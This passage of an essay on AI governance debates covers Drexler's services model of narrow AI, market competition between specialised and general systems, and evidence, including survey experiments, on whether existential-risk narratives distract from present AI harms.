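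Drexler's main example is translation. An excellent translator needs to know about history, psychology, chemistry and much else, but a translation system just takes in one text, produces another and stops. It can therefore have very broad knowledge while its task stays narrow. Definitions of narrow AI that refer to a "limited body of knowledge" leave out such systems.

The argument also covers rapid self-improvement, which many people associate with a single AI rewriting its own program:

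1. Advanced AI can speed up any task that people do.
2. Developing AI consists of tasks that people do.
3. So AI can speed up the development of AI, and no single system has to modify itself.

Drexler concluded that companies would have little reason to build risky, self-modifying agents, because a full set of services would already provide whatever such agents could offer.

AI could still cause harm under the proposal. One chapter is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", and its headings include empowering bad actors, producing addictive applications and making dangerous agents easier to build. A service that designs molecules could be as easy to misuse as the tools that Bengio and colleagues describe.

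### Would anyone choose the narrower product?

The usual objection to both proposals is that customers will buy general systems instead because they are more useful. A small business wants a single assistant that can read an invoice, notice a mistake, write to the supplier and update the accounts, even when something unexpected happens. Otherwise it would have to choose among 200 services and pay someone to connect them.

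Goldfeder and colleagues instead expect competition to favour specialists. They argue that, with limited computing power, a system that concentrates on one task should outperform one that also has to cover unrelated tasks. They find the same pattern in biology, where an organism suited to many environments is rarely the best adapted to any of them. AlphaFold offers some support for this in AI. By Aguirre's figures, it used only about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, yet it was better than any general model at its own task.

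But a narrow task can require broad knowledge. Aguirre points out that a self-driving car needs a great deal of knowledge about the world to be reliable enough for public roads, even though driving looks like one limited skill. A developer may find it cheaper to start with a general model than to teach a specialised one all of this from scratch.

Since 2019, general models have taken over much language work from specialised systems. Chatbots now translate, which Drexler had given as an example of a separate service, and the same models write code and read CVs. Specialised systems remain common in medical imaging and molecular biology, where the data are unusual and buyers want one thing done well.

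Companies have also built agents on a large scale, though mostly not the kind Drexler warned about. In a survey of 67 agents from December 2024, cited by Bengio and colleagues, most specialised in software engineering or using computers. These products do limited jobs, but many run on general-purpose models. Drexler's retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, argues that AI has developed much as the services model described, because systems with many components now dominate and "agentic" software mostly organises work on assigned tasks.

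The retrospective is largely right about products, but this improves safety less than it suggests. Drexler relies on diverse components that compete with, criticise and monitor each other. A company that uses the same general model for every role loses much of this protection, because the components may all share the same blind spots, as with the hospitals that relied on one model.

Drexler also presented the services model partly as a recommendation, which can be good even if the market doesn't adopt it. It would then need outside support. Aguirre suggests that limits on computation could provide this by making systems built from smaller, more understandable parts more practical than a single enormous model.

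### Does talk of AGI distract from present harm?

The belief that the worst danger comes from generality also influences where people direct their effort. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today, as *Big bang, low bar* (2024) recounts. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), a House of Lords committee also found fears for human survival exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that the schools of thought behind such fears "receive outsized resources".

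Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more sweeping criticism. In an abstract on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute, they trace the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that the movement's prejudices survive among people trying to build AGI, who talk about "safety" while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They call the beliefs behind this goal "TESCREAL", an acronym that begins with transhumanism, the belief that people should enhance themselves with technology. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. Either way, the history of an idea cannot show whether a risk is real or whether anyone has neglected another risk because of it.

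Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, highlights their objection to building a supposedly safe system whose uses are undefined. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a system advertised as able to do anything has no standard conditions to test it under. Gebru and Torres therefore favour systems with a well-defined scope. So do Aguirre and Drexler, though they start from the fears about advanced AI that Gebru and Torres criticise.

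Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more concerned with poor goals than with distraction. One of the six problems they describe is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A hospital that buys a chatbot before choosing its uses has this problem, because someone will have to choose and test those uses later, probably after staff have begun to depend on the chatbot. They also suggest dividing computing resources more evenly among many research goals. That would help with present harms only if some of the resources went to addressing them, and a company that gave up on AGI might spend the money on advertising software instead.

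Other writers think the two concerns are compatible. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* states this position in its title. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that existential-risk talk increased hype and investment, which then drew attention away from present harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry, but accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms.

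Experts' concerns are also spread across many risks rather than divided neatly into two camps. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). All three are possible with current AI and could get much worse with AGI.

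#### What the survey experiments found

The best direct evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each person read either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, the headlines were about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

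The table shows how existential-risk headlines changed the ratings:

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
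| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and a few would look significant by luck.

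If existential-risk headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the rating of impact in the second experiment fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, where margins of error calculated from the published figures are consistent with a drop of at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones throughout, whichever headlines they had read.

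This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses, but it doesn't show what years of such coverage would do. The ratings also didn't force anyone to choose between the two kinds of risk. A person can rate both 9 out of 10, but a research funder with £10 million cannot give £9 million to each. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some people to rank risks and sign a petition, but the main article reports only the ratings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes summarises the findings more carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

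Alarming messages may also be less effective than the critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

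#### Funding and lawmaking

Changing public opinion is only one way distraction could happen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple effect on individuals but doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

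People who worry about existential risk have gained influence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that a speech to the European Parliament repeated a public warning about the "risk of extinction from AI", and that Yoshua Bengio later chaired a working group on an EU code of practice. Neither fact shows that the EU did less about present harms as a result. To show that, a researcher would have to track budgets, staff and parliamentary time, and estimate how the EU would otherwise have used them.

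The critics' best example may be the removal of bias and privacy from the Safety Report in 2026. The harm this did, if any, depends on whether other bodies cover those subjects instead.

The stated reasons for the recent setbacks to rules on everyday harm did not include the risk of extinction. EU lawmakers cited late standards and rising costs when they delayed the duties for high-risk systems, and the CFPB cited its reading of the law when it dropped its tests for unequal effects.
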